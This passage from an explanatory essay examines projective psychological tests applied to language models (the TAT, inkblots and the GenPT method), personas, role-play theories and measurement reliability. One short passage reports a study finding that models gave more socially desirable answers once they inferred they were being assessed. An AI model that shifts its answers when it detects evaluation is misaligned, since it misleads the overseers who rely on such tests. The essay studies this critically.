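| Social causality | how well the story explains why people act as they do |
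| Aggression | how characters express and control hostile impulses |
| Self-esteem | how characters regard themselves |
| Identity | how clear and stable a character's sense of self is |

A story in which a stranger guides a lost child home would score high on affective quality, and one in which the stranger robs the child would score low. *From free association to free parameters* (Siefert, Dauphin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in people, ratings of affective quality and investment in relationships are associated with psychiatric distress and the risk of self-harm.

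Psychologists disagree about how much these tests reveal. Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that it supports only a few of the scores derived from the TAT and the Rorschach inkblot test. Woike and McAdams replied in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity* that the review was slanted and gave too much attention to misuse of the tests. When people take the TAT twice, several weeks apart, their scores for achievement motivation correlate at only about 0.3. Yet these scores correlate on average at about 0.2 with outcomes such as income and school performance, slightly more than questionnaire scores do. Scored with an earlier version of SCORS-G, the stories of patients with borderline personality disorder showed more malevolent relationships, as its developers expected. But in a study of the newer version, patients with antisocial personality disorder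 did not score lower on moral standards than other patients, although a weak conscience is typical of the disorder. As with free association, evidence from people does not show that the scores mean anything for a language model.

### The three stages of GenPT

*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), short for Generative Projective Testing, describes the most elaborate projective test for language models. It tests models playing a persona described in the system prompt. Fifteen of the personas are anime characters. For tests of depression and suicidal thoughts, it uses sets of 15 profiles of people seeking mental health support.

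The researchers made new test materials because the old ones may be in models' training data. When they showed Google's Gemini a TAT card, it correctly identified the card as 12F and listed common interpretations. But the reply they print mentions their project, GenPT, so Gemini probably had some information about it, perhaps from an earlier conversation. That makes it harder to tell what Gemini had learned about the card in training.

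Using image generators, the researchers produced 28 ambiguous scenes and 13 inkblots, and they also compiled 97 sentence openings. Psychologists and art experts reviewed the new materials. The test then has three stages:

1. **Responses.** The model, in character, tells stories about 8 pictures, describes 10 inkblots and completes 20 sentences, such as "I feel that my father is always ...".
2. **Scoring.** A second model rates each story on the eight SCORS-G dimensions, counts 22 features of the inkblot descriptions, and rates each completed sentence from 0 (very positive) to 6 (severely conflicted).
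3. **Diagnosis.** The scoring model receives a new prompt with the scores and its explanations of them. It then estimates the character's personality traits or rates the risk of depression or suicide from 0 to 3.

The inkblot scores show how much clinical theory the method carries over from people. For example, GenPT measures emotional control as

2FC − (CF + 2C + C′ + Y + V)

FC counts the responses in which shape matters more than colour, CF those in which colour matters more, and C those that mention only colour. The remaining terms count responses to greys, shading and depth. A character with three FC responses and one CF scores 5, and a character with one FC and two C scores −2. Clinicians associate pure colour responses with poorly controlled emotion, but a model trained to describe images may mention colour for other reasons.

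Wang and colleagues tried three small models as scorer and diagnostician in GenPT: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini. All three worked from the same responses, so any differences between their results come from the coding and diagnosis. These models were given only a prompt, but small models can learn to score stories well through fine-tuning. Siefert and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on more than 1,500 expert-rated narratives for each of two SCORS-G dimensions. The models' averaged ratings were acceptably close to the experts' in 97 per cent of cases on one dimension and 92 per cent on the other.

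### Flattering answers

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, as job applicants may do when they exaggerate how organised they are. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study which found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 gave more desirable answers once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were being assessed. For example, their answers became more extraverted and less neurotic.

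Wang and colleagues compared GenPT with standard questionnaires in a neutral condition and under two framings. In one, the character was at a job interview and should show its best self. In the other, it was in a confidential counselling room and should answer honestly. They measured two things. Weighted kappa measures how well the framed results agree with the neutral ones, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect:

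κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Near misses get partial credit, so on a four-level scale, a difference of one level counts as two-thirds of an agreement. The second measure is the share of changes that went in the more common direction. If eight scores fall and two rise, it is 0.8. These are the results for depression and suicidal thoughts, with an arrow for the more common direction:

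| | κ, job interview | Share in one direction | κ, counselling room | Share in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depression** | | | | |
| Questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.52 ↓ | 0.76 | 0.51 ↓ |
| GenPT, Qwen | −0.17 | 0.55 ↓ | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| GenPT, Phi | −0.07 | 0.62 ↓ | −0.20 | 0.60 ↓ |
| GenPT, Intern | −0.20 | 0.82 ↓ | −0.15 | 0.57 ↑ |
| **Suicidal thoughts** | | | | |
| Questionnaire | 0.67 | 0.71 ↓ | 0.79 | 0.88 ↓ |
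| GenPT, Qwen | −0.11 | 0.56 ↓ | 0.05 | 0.60 ↑ |
| GenPT, Phi | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.60 ↓ |
| GenPT, Intern | −0.42 | 0.55 ↑ | −0.05 | 0.78 ↑ |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, where most changes were towards a healthier answer. They call this a textbook sign of faking good and conclude that GenPT avoids it.

That explanation fits the job interview result but fits the counselling result poorly. People tend to disclose more distress when they expect confidentiality, yet these answers became healthier, and more consistently than in the job interview. Perhaps a mention of counselling leads the model to portray someone who is getting help. The share of 0.88 does not show how many answers changed, since it could mean 7 changes out of 8 or 88 out of 100.

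GenPT's apparent resistance to bias may be instability, since random diagnoses would also show no consistent bias. Its agreement with its own neutral results on depression and suicidal thoughts was at or below chance in nearly every case. Wang and colleagues classify low agreement without a consistent direction as noise in their own guide to the two measures. They attribute the low agreement to having only one score per character. A small sample makes κ imprecise, but it does not explain why all twelve values are 0.05 or lower.

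In one case, with Intern as the coder, the job interview framing changed 11 of the 15 depression scores, 9 of them towards better health. This split is more lopsided than the questionnaire's 0.71 for suicidal thoughts in the same framing. Wang and colleagues do not count it as faking good, because their definition also requires high agreement. It is not strong evidence of bias either, since chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7 per cent of the time.

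GenPT was more stable for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, with κ between 0.23 and 0.63. The questionnaire was still much more stable, with κ of 0.84 and 0.85.

Wang and colleagues argue that ambiguous pictures hide the purpose of the test and so get around the training that makes models give acceptable answers. But they instruct the model to "engage with the projective test stimuli in character", which identifies the test as projective. New pictures prevent a model from repeating memorised answers to old cards, but a model trained on text about projective tests may still have learned that psychologists associate bleak stories with depression.

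### The counselling conversation

A good test of depression should also detect changes in a person's condition. Wang and colleagues therefore placed a long counselling conversation before the test. In it, a sympathetic psychologist helps the character see problems differently, cope with them and find support. They expected the risk scores to fall.

With Qwen as the coder, the average depression score changed by 0.80 levels, compared with 0.08 for the questionnaire. The average score for suicidal thoughts changed by 0.20, compared with 0.10. Random instability alone is unlikely to explain the change in depression, because the depression scores it gave under the other two framings had almost no consistent shift up or down.

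However, the depression score changed by only 0.07 with Intern and not at all with Phi, although both used the same responses as Qwen. These results cannot all be accurate, since Qwen's would suggest that counselling had a large effect on the character's depression and Phi's that it had none.

The questionnaire's 0.08 may also measure something different, because if 15 characters each move by a whole number of levels, the average can be 0.07 or 0.13 but not 0.08. The researchers probably averaged changes in individual answers, which are not directly comparable with changes in an overall diagnosis. They could also have included an equally long conversation about an unrelated subject, to test whether the counselling mattered or whether any long, friendly conversation would have had the same effect.

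### Recovering the character in the prompt

To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues compared each diagnosis with the label attached to the character. The paper reports proportions and averages, which correspond to these counts. The last row shows what random guessing would achieve on average:

| | Big Five levels correct, out of 75 | Personality type letters wrong, out of 60 | Depression levels correct, out of 15 | Suicide levels correct, out of 15 |
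|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| GenPT, Qwen | 25 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| GenPT, Phi | 18 | 33 | 6 | 4 |
| GenPT, Intern | 22 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Random guessing | 15 | 30 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The questionnaires have a slight advantage on the Big Five and a clearer one on the four-letter Myers-Briggs types. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about personality resemble the wording of the character descriptions. For example, a question about shyness is easy to answer for a character described as shy. With Phi as the coder, GenPT got more Myers-Briggs letters wrong than random guessing would.

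Wang and colleagues conclude that GenPT is more accurate than the questionnaire for depression and suicidal thoughts, but it would take many more than 15 profiles to tell. The best results are only 6 correct out of 15, and random guessing would do at least that well about 15 per cent of the time. They also write that GenPT's advantage on these tasks is larger than the differences between its three coders, but on suicidal thoughts the coders range from 1 correct to 6, while the questionnaire gets 3. The collection from which they drew the 15 profiles contains 1,338.

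Even perfect scores would have limited meaning, because the correct answer is based on a character described in the prompt. The researchers withheld the risk labels, but each profile describes the person's mental health and current problems. If GenPT diagnoses depression correctly, the stories have carried information about depression from the profile to the diagnosis. This reveals nothing about any mood the model itself may have.

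Recovering an assigned persona is still a useful check on validity, because a test that cannot detect a character stated in the prompt is unlikely to detect anything subtler. Two comparisons would make the check more informative. The diagnosing model could read the character description directly, which would show the highest accuracy to expect from it. The model playing the character could also write something mundane, such as a note to a neighbour, which would show whether the ambiguous pictures reveal more than ordinary writing does.

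The anime characters' personality labels come from an online community that classifies fictional characters, and a model may have read such discussions in training. It could then play a character according to the fans' label even if the description in the prompt did not support it. Using new inkblots does not prevent this contamination.

To show that GenPT finds a hidden state, researchers would need a model that has the state but whose prompt doesn't describe it. They could fine-tune a model to behave in a depressed way and see whether GenPT detects this when the prompt doesn't mention depression.

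### Tests without an assigned character

Dzega and colleagues gave the TAT to 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without assigning them characters. They used seven of the original cards, three wordings of the instructions and three repetitions, so each model told 63 stories. Four models then scored the stories on SCORS-G. On 90 stories with published expert ratings, these four models' scores differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average, and their rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.60 to 0.68. The wording of the instructions had a statistically detectable effect on only two of the eight SCORS-G dimensions.

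On a seven-point scale, average scores were highest for social causality, complexity and identity (6.2 to 6.4) and lowest for aggression, self-esteem and moral standards (4.9 to 5.5). Dzega and colleagues conclude that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression", which is an odd description of scores around 5.

A simpler explanation is that many of the stories contain little aggression. Under GenPT's scoring prompt, the coder gives a neutral 4 when a story has no evidence on a dimension. If Dzega and colleagues' coders did something similar, a model that handles aggression at level 6 in half of its stories and leaves it out of the rest would average 5. Dzega and colleagues suggest that models may avoid hostile content because of their training, but say their study cannot distinguish avoidance from a real limitation.

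The researchers also report that newer and larger models consistently scored higher, but there are several exceptions. GPT-4o mini scored 5.9, slightly above the newer and larger GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above its successor. GPT-5 scored highest, at 6.7, but it was one of the four coders, so it helped to mark its own stories. A high score may also mainly reflect writing skill, because in people the dimensions on which the models did best correlate with measures of intelligence.

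The picture also affects the score. The models scored lowest on two cards, one showing a silhouette at a bright window and the other a huddled figure with a gun nearby. People also tell darker stories about these cards.

An earlier study, *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025), tested GPT-4o and QvQ-72B, a model from Alibaba, on 30 of the 31 cards. Most scores were between 3 and 5. The researchers described the two models as having distinct psychological profiles, and had a third model turn the results into a "psychological report". The scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o received some 6s, although the published scoring criteria run only from 1 to 5. Kundu and Goswami chose the test partly because they believed that few of its pictures were available online, which is doubtful if Gemini can name a card by its number.

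### What "projection" could mean for a model

Kundu and Goswami print a story that GPT-4o told about a picture of two women. In it, Eleanor and her sister Rose hurry along a rocky shore with a journal from their father's study, afraid that he is involved in something dangerous. If a patient told this story, a psychologist could ask about the patient's father and compare the story with the patient's life. GPT-4o has no father, and the plot could come from the many thrillers in its training data in which someone finds a mysterious journal.

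In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the Rorschach test once each to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini. Grok said that one inkblot reminded it of art projects "we did in school". In a person, a false memory like this might be a clinical symptom, but Grok and Gemini gave usable answers only after the researchers told them to respond as a human test-taker. Csigó and Cserey warn against treating the responses as evidence of an "inner world". When GPT-4o and Grok softened an aggressive interpretation, for example by turning a fight into a dance, the researchers thought this might reflect the companies' safety policies rather than a psychological defence.

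Freud's version of projection requires impulses that someone keeps out of awareness, and nobody has shown that language models have any. The closest analogy is with post-training, which discourages some of the text a base model would otherwise produce. If ambiguous pictures reduce the effect of this training, as Wang and colleagues propose, a post-trained model's stories should resemble the base model's stories more than its direct answers resemble the base model's direct answers. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same pictures and questions. A positive result would show that post-training affects stories less than direct answers, but not that the model was in conflict with itself.

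Assimilative projection applies more easily to language models. The less a prompt specifies, the more the story depends on what the model has learned and on anything else in its context, such as a persona. But this is true of any vague request for a story, whether or not it is part of a psychological test. Described without the term "projection", the TAT is narrative prompting with standard pictures and a standard scoring scale. It measures how a model portrays people in unclear situations: how kind they are, how well the story explains their actions, and how much they care about each other.

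That can be worth measuring. A company that runs a companion chatbot might want to know whether a supposedly warm character keeps telling stories in which people betray each other, or whether a long, unhappy conversation makes the character's stories darker. If the company only wants to confirm that the character is as outgoing as its description, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a questionnaire would do this slightly better with far less work.

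## Whose opinion a generated story expresses

In GenPT, the prompt described a character whose personality the stories were supposed to reveal. Most prompts for stories don't do this. If a model writes many stories in which people fear strangers, a researcher who wants to call this an opinion has to work out whose opinion it is.

### Several views in one story

Here is an invented example:

> Everyone in our village knows that strangers bring trouble. When a pedlar knocked during the snowstorm, old Marta bolted the door and told her grandson that the man would rob them. "He just sounds cold," said the boy. In the morning they found the pedlar frozen on the step, holding a loaf he had meant to share. We all told Marta she had done the right thing.

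At least seven views of strangers could lie behind it:

| Candidate | Possible view |
|---|---|
| Marta, a character | Strangers are dangerous |
| The boy, another character | This one isn't |
| The narrator | Strangers bring trouble, and Marta was right |
| The implied author | Fear of strangers can do more harm than strangers do |
| The genre | A stranger at the door is either a threat or a test of kindness |
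| The assistant persona | Most strangers are harmless, but children should be careful |
| The people who wrote the training data | They disagree with each other |

The narrator is the voice that tells the story, in this case a villager who sides with Marta. The *implied author* is the person a reader would imagine behind the story. No sentence in the story criticises Marta, but the pedlar was harmless and her fear killed him, so most readers would assume that whoever wrote the story disapproves of her suspicion. The genre supplies a convention rather than an opinion, since strangers in folk tales rarely just ask the way and leave. The assistant persona is the helpful character that users of a post-trained model normally talk to, and asking it directly about strangers would reveal its view.

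A coder who follows the narrator would therefore record almost the opposite of one who infers the implied author's view.

Even older models could distinguish a character's view from the narrator's. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a passage in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the passage described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. Pat's mistake in the second text is not evidence that the model has the physics wrong.

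A mistake that nobody in the story corrects is harder to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an article on Anthropic's alignment research blog, gives the example of a character who claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have intended the mistake, may not know the right temperature, or may have chosen the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. Asking the model directly for the boiling point of water helps to check whether it knows the answer. But a correct answer doesn't show that the mistake was intentional. Bhagat and colleagues' study of Indian stories suggests that models sometimes fail to use facts they know.

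### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas used a toy experiment to show how a model can learn from people who disagree without adopting any single view. He imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe the statements in set A, B-type authors believe those in set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements that the author believes.

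Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small language model on them, without telling it which type of author wrote each one. Of the new articles the model then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the remaining 36 per cent only with an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another, but about two-thirds of them each kept to a single coherent set of beliefs.

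Probability theory explains how a model can do this. Suppose that A and B are equally large and have no statements in common. The first statement in an article comes from A half of the time, because A-type authors always choose from A, B-type authors never do, and O-type authors do so half of the time. Once a statement from A appears, the author can't be B-type. An A-type author was also twice as likely as an O-type author to choose that particular statement, because O-type authors have twice as many to choose from. If the first k statements all come from A, the probability that the author is A-type is therefore

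P(A-type) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)^k)

This probability is 67 per cent after one statement from A and 97 per cent after five. The probability that the next statement comes from A rises from 50 per cent at the start to 83 per cent after one such statement and more than 98 per cent after five. A good model of the encyclopedia would therefore seem undecided at first, then quickly become firm in whichever direction the article happened to begin.

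Andreas also found that a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal activity at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. If each token represents one statement, no method could do much better, because one O-type author in 16 would choose all five statements from the same set by chance. About 2 per cent of all articles would therefore look like the work of another type. When Andreas started the model in the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

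He concluded that there is no reason to expect a model trained on such text, as a whole, to have a belief about any particular statement. The beliefs belong to the authors it models in each context.

This matters for any method that pools many generated texts. Half of the statements in the whole encyclopedia come from A, but the same would be true if O-type authors had written all of it. A researcher therefore can't use the overall share to tell two opposing camps from a group of authors who each contradict themselves, and has to check which views occur together in the same text.

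Real documents are much messier than these lists, and the models of 2022 did not always stay coherent within a single document. In another of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 was given a text whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. In GPT-3's continuation, the narrator recalled that their mother always used to make it. The argument applies most directly to base models, because post-training rewards a model for responding as one particular assistant instead of imitating every author.

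### The role-play account

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The prompt suggests a part, and the model continues the text as someone in that part might. They distinguish the *simulator*, which is the base model together with the program that draws words from it, from the *simulacra*, the characters it can produce. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs, but they argue that the simulator has none and that there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

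Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot can play without choosing one, by keeping each answer consistent with the earlier ones and naming an object that fits them at the end. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

Generated stories can work in the same way. If a program stops the story about Marta just after she bolts the door and generates a hundred endings, the pedlar may be a thief in some and a kind man in others. Only some of the endings would imply an author who disapproves of Marta's suspicion. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to its chosen object by recording it in hidden notes. Many current models generate reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning may include a plan for the ending.

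If the role-play account is right, von Csefalvay's advice to ask for a story to get the truth can't work. On that account, the assistant that gives a cautious direct answer and the narrator of the story are both characters, and neither is hiding the model's real opinion.

Critics object that the account is difficult to test. In *Mask or Mind?* (2026), a work in progress, Berger and Dung point out that a model that plays a believer well enough will behave just like a believer. They also show that researchers use "role-play" to name several different theories. Some researchers claim that everything a model produces is role-play, while others allow that a model sometimes acts on beliefs of its own. Shanahan's position has changed. Berger and Dung report that in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) he suggests it may be best to describe some chatbots as having beliefs and intentions.

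Berger and Dung discuss a possible dividing line from Chalmers, who distinguishes playing a character from *realizing* it. If a model never drops a character, calling its behavior role-play no longer helps predict what it will do, and the model has the character's quasi-beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies a similar standard to desires, asking whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. By this standard, Marta's fear of strangers is not the model's belief, because the model drops it as soon as the story ends.

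Other critics argue that a character can have beliefs even if the model has none. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive replies. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the character is located in the conversation between the user and the model, so it doesn't matter which machines process the replies. Chalmers similarly attributes quasi-beliefs to something tied to a particular conversation rather than to the model in the abstract.

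Keeling and Street compare a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two people play a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. We can predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but we can explain it more simply by referring to the minds of the two players. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with a chatbot has no such simpler explanation, so the chatbot's character plausibly has beliefs, at least on Dennett's view of belief.

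Even if this is correct, it doesn't apply to Marta. Keeling and Street exclude ordinary fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins, and Marta is much more like Frodo than a chatbot's character, because no user talks to her. The assistant that the user asked for the story is a better candidate.

Marks and colleagues describe that assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates. They believe that a base model learns to simulate many personas and that post-training then selects and refines one of them. On this view, when a chatbot writes a fairy tale, the model simulates an assistant, who tells the story in the voice of a villager, who quotes Marta. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model also has goals of its own, apart from the assistant's.

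### How context and training change the answers

If the assistant is one persona among many, the beliefs a model expresses should depend on the persona it has been given. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested this with the 18-item questionnaire they gave to the two versions of Llama, which measures how far respondents see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. They gave it ten times to each of eight post-trained models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the results with scores from 5,171 adults. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive" and the smallest on "enticing".

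They then repeated the questionnaire in different contexts:

| Context | Effect on the average scores |
|---|---|
| "You are an AI agent." or "You are a philosopher." | No clear change |
| "You are a tax accountant." | Small changes |
| The same, but "who helps clients evade taxes" | Lower on "good" and "safe", higher on "alive" |
| A 171-word prompt on mindfulness and boundless care | Higher on "safe" and "alive" |
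| A 60-message conversation between two copies of the model | Higher on all four scales |

The one-sentence identities had more effect on answers to a second questionnaire, which covered subjects such as morality, authority and nature. For example, the philosopher leaned towards a spiritual view of reality, and both tax accountants leaned towards a human-centred view of nature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the accountant who helps with tax evasion and denied being that person, so a system prompt does not always replace the assistant persona.

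Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that beliefs about the world lie deeper than any persona. The small effect of the identity sentences fits this idea, but a single conversation raised all four scores. The effect of the mindfulness prompt is also weaker evidence of a change in belief than it seems, because the prompt describes a worldview that the models may partly have repeated.

The comparison between the base and post-trained versions of Llama covered only one pair of models and used different question formats for each. The base model completed a plain transcript in which an "Assistant" answers a "User", so even its answers came from a character and may not represent the people who wrote its training data. The post-trained model scored below the human range on three scales, but that range covers only one standard deviation on either side of the average. If human scores are roughly normally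 distributed, about one person in six also scores below it.

Stories may differ from questionnaire answers, since the basic stories that Pan and colleagues collected from other post-trained models were mostly cheerful. If both findings hold for the same model, it can describe the world as fairly unsafe in a questionnaire and still fill its fiction with friendly people.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined how far a persona's beliefs carry over into the rest of a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3.3 70B personas such as Charles Darwin and tested it on false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. A system prompt alone made the model identify itself as the right person every time, but it had little effect on the output of a *truth probe*, a classifier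 that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true.

The effects of training a persona into the model depended on the method. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model defended only 14 per cent of the false claims when the researchers replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A more intensive method, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, raised this to 62 per cent. The probe's scores rose by 0.05 with the first method and 0.12 with the second, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

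A story in the voice of a prompted character is poor evidence of what the model would treat as true elsewhere. Text in the voice of a character that a company has trained into its chatbot may be better evidence, and a researcher can test how firmly the chatbot holds its views by challenging them.

### Separating the sources

Suppose a stranger is dangerous in 70 per cent of a model's fairy tales and 10 per cent of its workplace stories. With equal numbers of each, the average is 40 per cent, which describes neither genre. With 900 fairy tales and 100 workplace stories, it is 64 per cent, and with the numbers reversed, it is 16 per cent. The average mostly depends on how many stories of each genre the researcher asked for.

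A better design keeps the topic fixed and varies the possible sources of the opinion. Every story could be about a stranger who asks someone for help, while the researcher changes the genre, the narrator, the system prompt and the version of the model. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Condition | Dangerous in fairy tales | Dangerous in workplace stories |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model, no system prompt, a local person narrates | 70% | 10% |
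| Same, but the stranger narrates | 20% | 3% |
| Same as the first row, but the system prompt describes a retired detective | 72% | 30% |
| Same as the first row, but with the base model | 71% | 25% |

In these results, how dangerous the stranger is depends heavily on the narrator in both genres. The detective persona triples the share of workplace stories with a dangerous stranger but hardly affects fairy tales, where the convention of the dangerous stranger is already strong. Post-training seems to have made strangers in workplace stories less threatening without changing the fairy tales. A study of only fairy tales would therefore suggest that neither post-training nor the system prompt matters.

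The table changes only one thing at a time within each genre, so it would miss combined effects. For example, the detective might make strangers more dangerous only when a local person narrates. Testing every combination of two genres, two narrators, two system prompts and two versions of the model takes 16 conditions, or 1,600 stories at 100 per condition. The base model may not follow an instruction to tell a story, so the researcher can give both versions the same opening lines to continue. Otherwise, a difference in format could look like an effect of post-training.

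The design also needs a baseline, such as the same stories with a neighbour in place of the stranger. The original figures, 70 per cent of fairy tales and 10 per cent of workplace stories with a dangerous stranger, are compatible with different results. If neighbours are dangerous in 65 per cent of fairy tales and 5 per cent of workplace stories, making the character a stranger adds five percentage points in both genres. If the figures for neighbours are 30 and 9 per cent, it adds 40 points in fairy tales and one in workplace stories, so the association between strangers and danger is almost entirely limited to fairy tales.

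Whether an effect stays constant can depend on how the researcher measures it. Increases from 5 to 10 per cent and from 65 to 70 per cent are both five percentage points, but the first doubles the share and the second raises it by a thirteenth. The researcher should choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results. Detecting small effects also requires many stories. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 65 and 70 per cent at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 1,400 fairy tales about strangers and as many about neighbours.

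If the five-point gap remains in every condition, regardless of narrator or system prompt, then no single character, genre or persona in the experiment explains it, and it would be reasonable to attribute the association to the model. The gap probably comes from the training text if the base model has it too, or from the developer's post-training if only the post-trained version has it.

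## Whether a reading repeats and agrees with other measurements

An association can hold for every narrator and system prompt in one experiment and still disappear when another researcher words the prompts differently. It can also repeat perfectly in stories but have no support in the model's other output. Repeating a measurement tests its reliability, and comparing it with other kinds of measurement is one test of its validity. If the results vary widely between repetitions, they can't agree closely with other measurements.

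### How far off a share can be

Suppose that the stranger is dangerous in half of 1,000 stories, all from one prompt. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 47 to 53 per cent, allows for the differences the researcher would see with another 1,000 stories from that prompt. Rewording the prompt could change the share by much more. With P prompts and n stories from each, the error is

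error = √(prompt variance / P + sampling variance / (P × n))

The prompt variance describes how much the long-run share differs from one prompt to another. The sampling variance describes how much single stories differ under the same prompt, and is about 0.25 when the share is near one half. If shares typically differ between prompts by 0.10 (one standard deviation), the prompt variance is 0.10², or 0.01, and the errors are as follows:

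| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total stories | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.023 |

With one prompt, the interval should really run from about 30 to 70 per cent. Spreading the same 1,000 stories over twenty prompts narrows it to between 45 and 55 per cent. Generating 20,000 stories from those twenty prompts narrows it only a little more, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of prompts.

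To estimate the prompt variance, the researcher calculates a share for each prompt, finds the variance of those shares, and subtracts the part that comes from sampling. With 50 stories per prompt, sampling contributes 0.25/50, or 0.005. If the shares have a variance of 0.015, the prompt variance is 0.010. This calculation requires more than one prompt, so the results of a single-prompt study can't show how much the wording mattered.

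The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the conclusion is meant to cover. Twenty close paraphrases of "Write a story about a stranger" would make the prompt variance look too small. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, point out that there is no natural distribution of wordings, so the analyst has to choose one, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

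Using more prompts does not correct a coder's errors, because a coder who mistakes reserve for menace will do so under every prompt. A second coder therefore has to code the same stories.

Repeating a measurement on a new version of a model differs from repeating it on the same version, because a changed result may be correct. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) gave six models 30 everyday tasks, 100 times each. Asked to work out a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 added 9.0 per cent on average and GPT-4o added 13.1 per cent. Asked to correct the grammar of a note containing Pittsburgh slang, Llama 2 kept the slang at least 70 per cent of the time and Llama 3 only 6 per cent. These differences don't make the measurement unreliable, but they do mean that a finding about Llama 2 can't be assumed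 to hold for Llama 3. Companies can also change a model without renaming it, so Scherrer and colleagues recorded when they sent each query.

### Comparing two concept maps

Because concept maps have no single share to compare, a simple alternative is to measure their overlap, which is the number of links two maps have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a researcher runs a mapping program twice from the same seed, and each map has 40 links, 25 of which appear in both. The two maps contain 40 + 40 − 25 = 55 different links, so the overlap is 25/55, or about 45 per cent.

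That overlap is far greater than chance would produce. If both maps cover the same 30 concepts, there are 435 possible links, and two random selections of 40 would share only three or four, an overlap of about 5 per cent. But 15 of the 40 links on each map are missing from the other, so a single link on a single map is weak evidence. The overlap between two maps of the same model also provides a baseline for comparing different models. If a second model's map overlaps with the first map by 42 per cent, the two models differ barely more than two maps of the first model do.

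Two maps aren't enough to tell why they differ. Perhaps the same 25 links appear in every run and the other 15 are new each time. Or each run may draw from a pool of 64 possible links, each with a 62.5 per cent chance of appearing, which would also produce maps with an average of 40 links and 25 in common. A third run would help to distinguish these cases. If the same 25 links always appear, all three maps would share them, and the researcher could keep those and discard the rest. If the links come from a pool, the three maps would share only about 16, and it would make more sense to report how often each link appears.

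A small difference between two runs can also grow, because Feldman and colleagues' program asks GPT-3 about every new concept it finds. If "coyote" is missing from the first reply, all the links the program would have found through "coyote" may be missing too. To avoid counting one chance omission several times, the researcher can compare only the links between concepts that the program asked about in both runs.

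### When the wording changes the answer

Much of the evidence on rewording comes from asking models that are now several generations old direct questions about morality and politics. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models more than 1,300 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting her. The rest were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They asked about each scenario in six ways, using three question templates and both orders of the two actions, and averaged the answers.

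Very different patterns of answers can produce the same average. Suppose one model always chooses the first action under three of the wordings and always chooses the second under the other three. Another model chooses each action half the time under every wording. Both average 50 per cent, but the first model gives a definite answer that depends on the wording, while the second shows no preference under any wording.

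Scherrer and colleagues separated these situations using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

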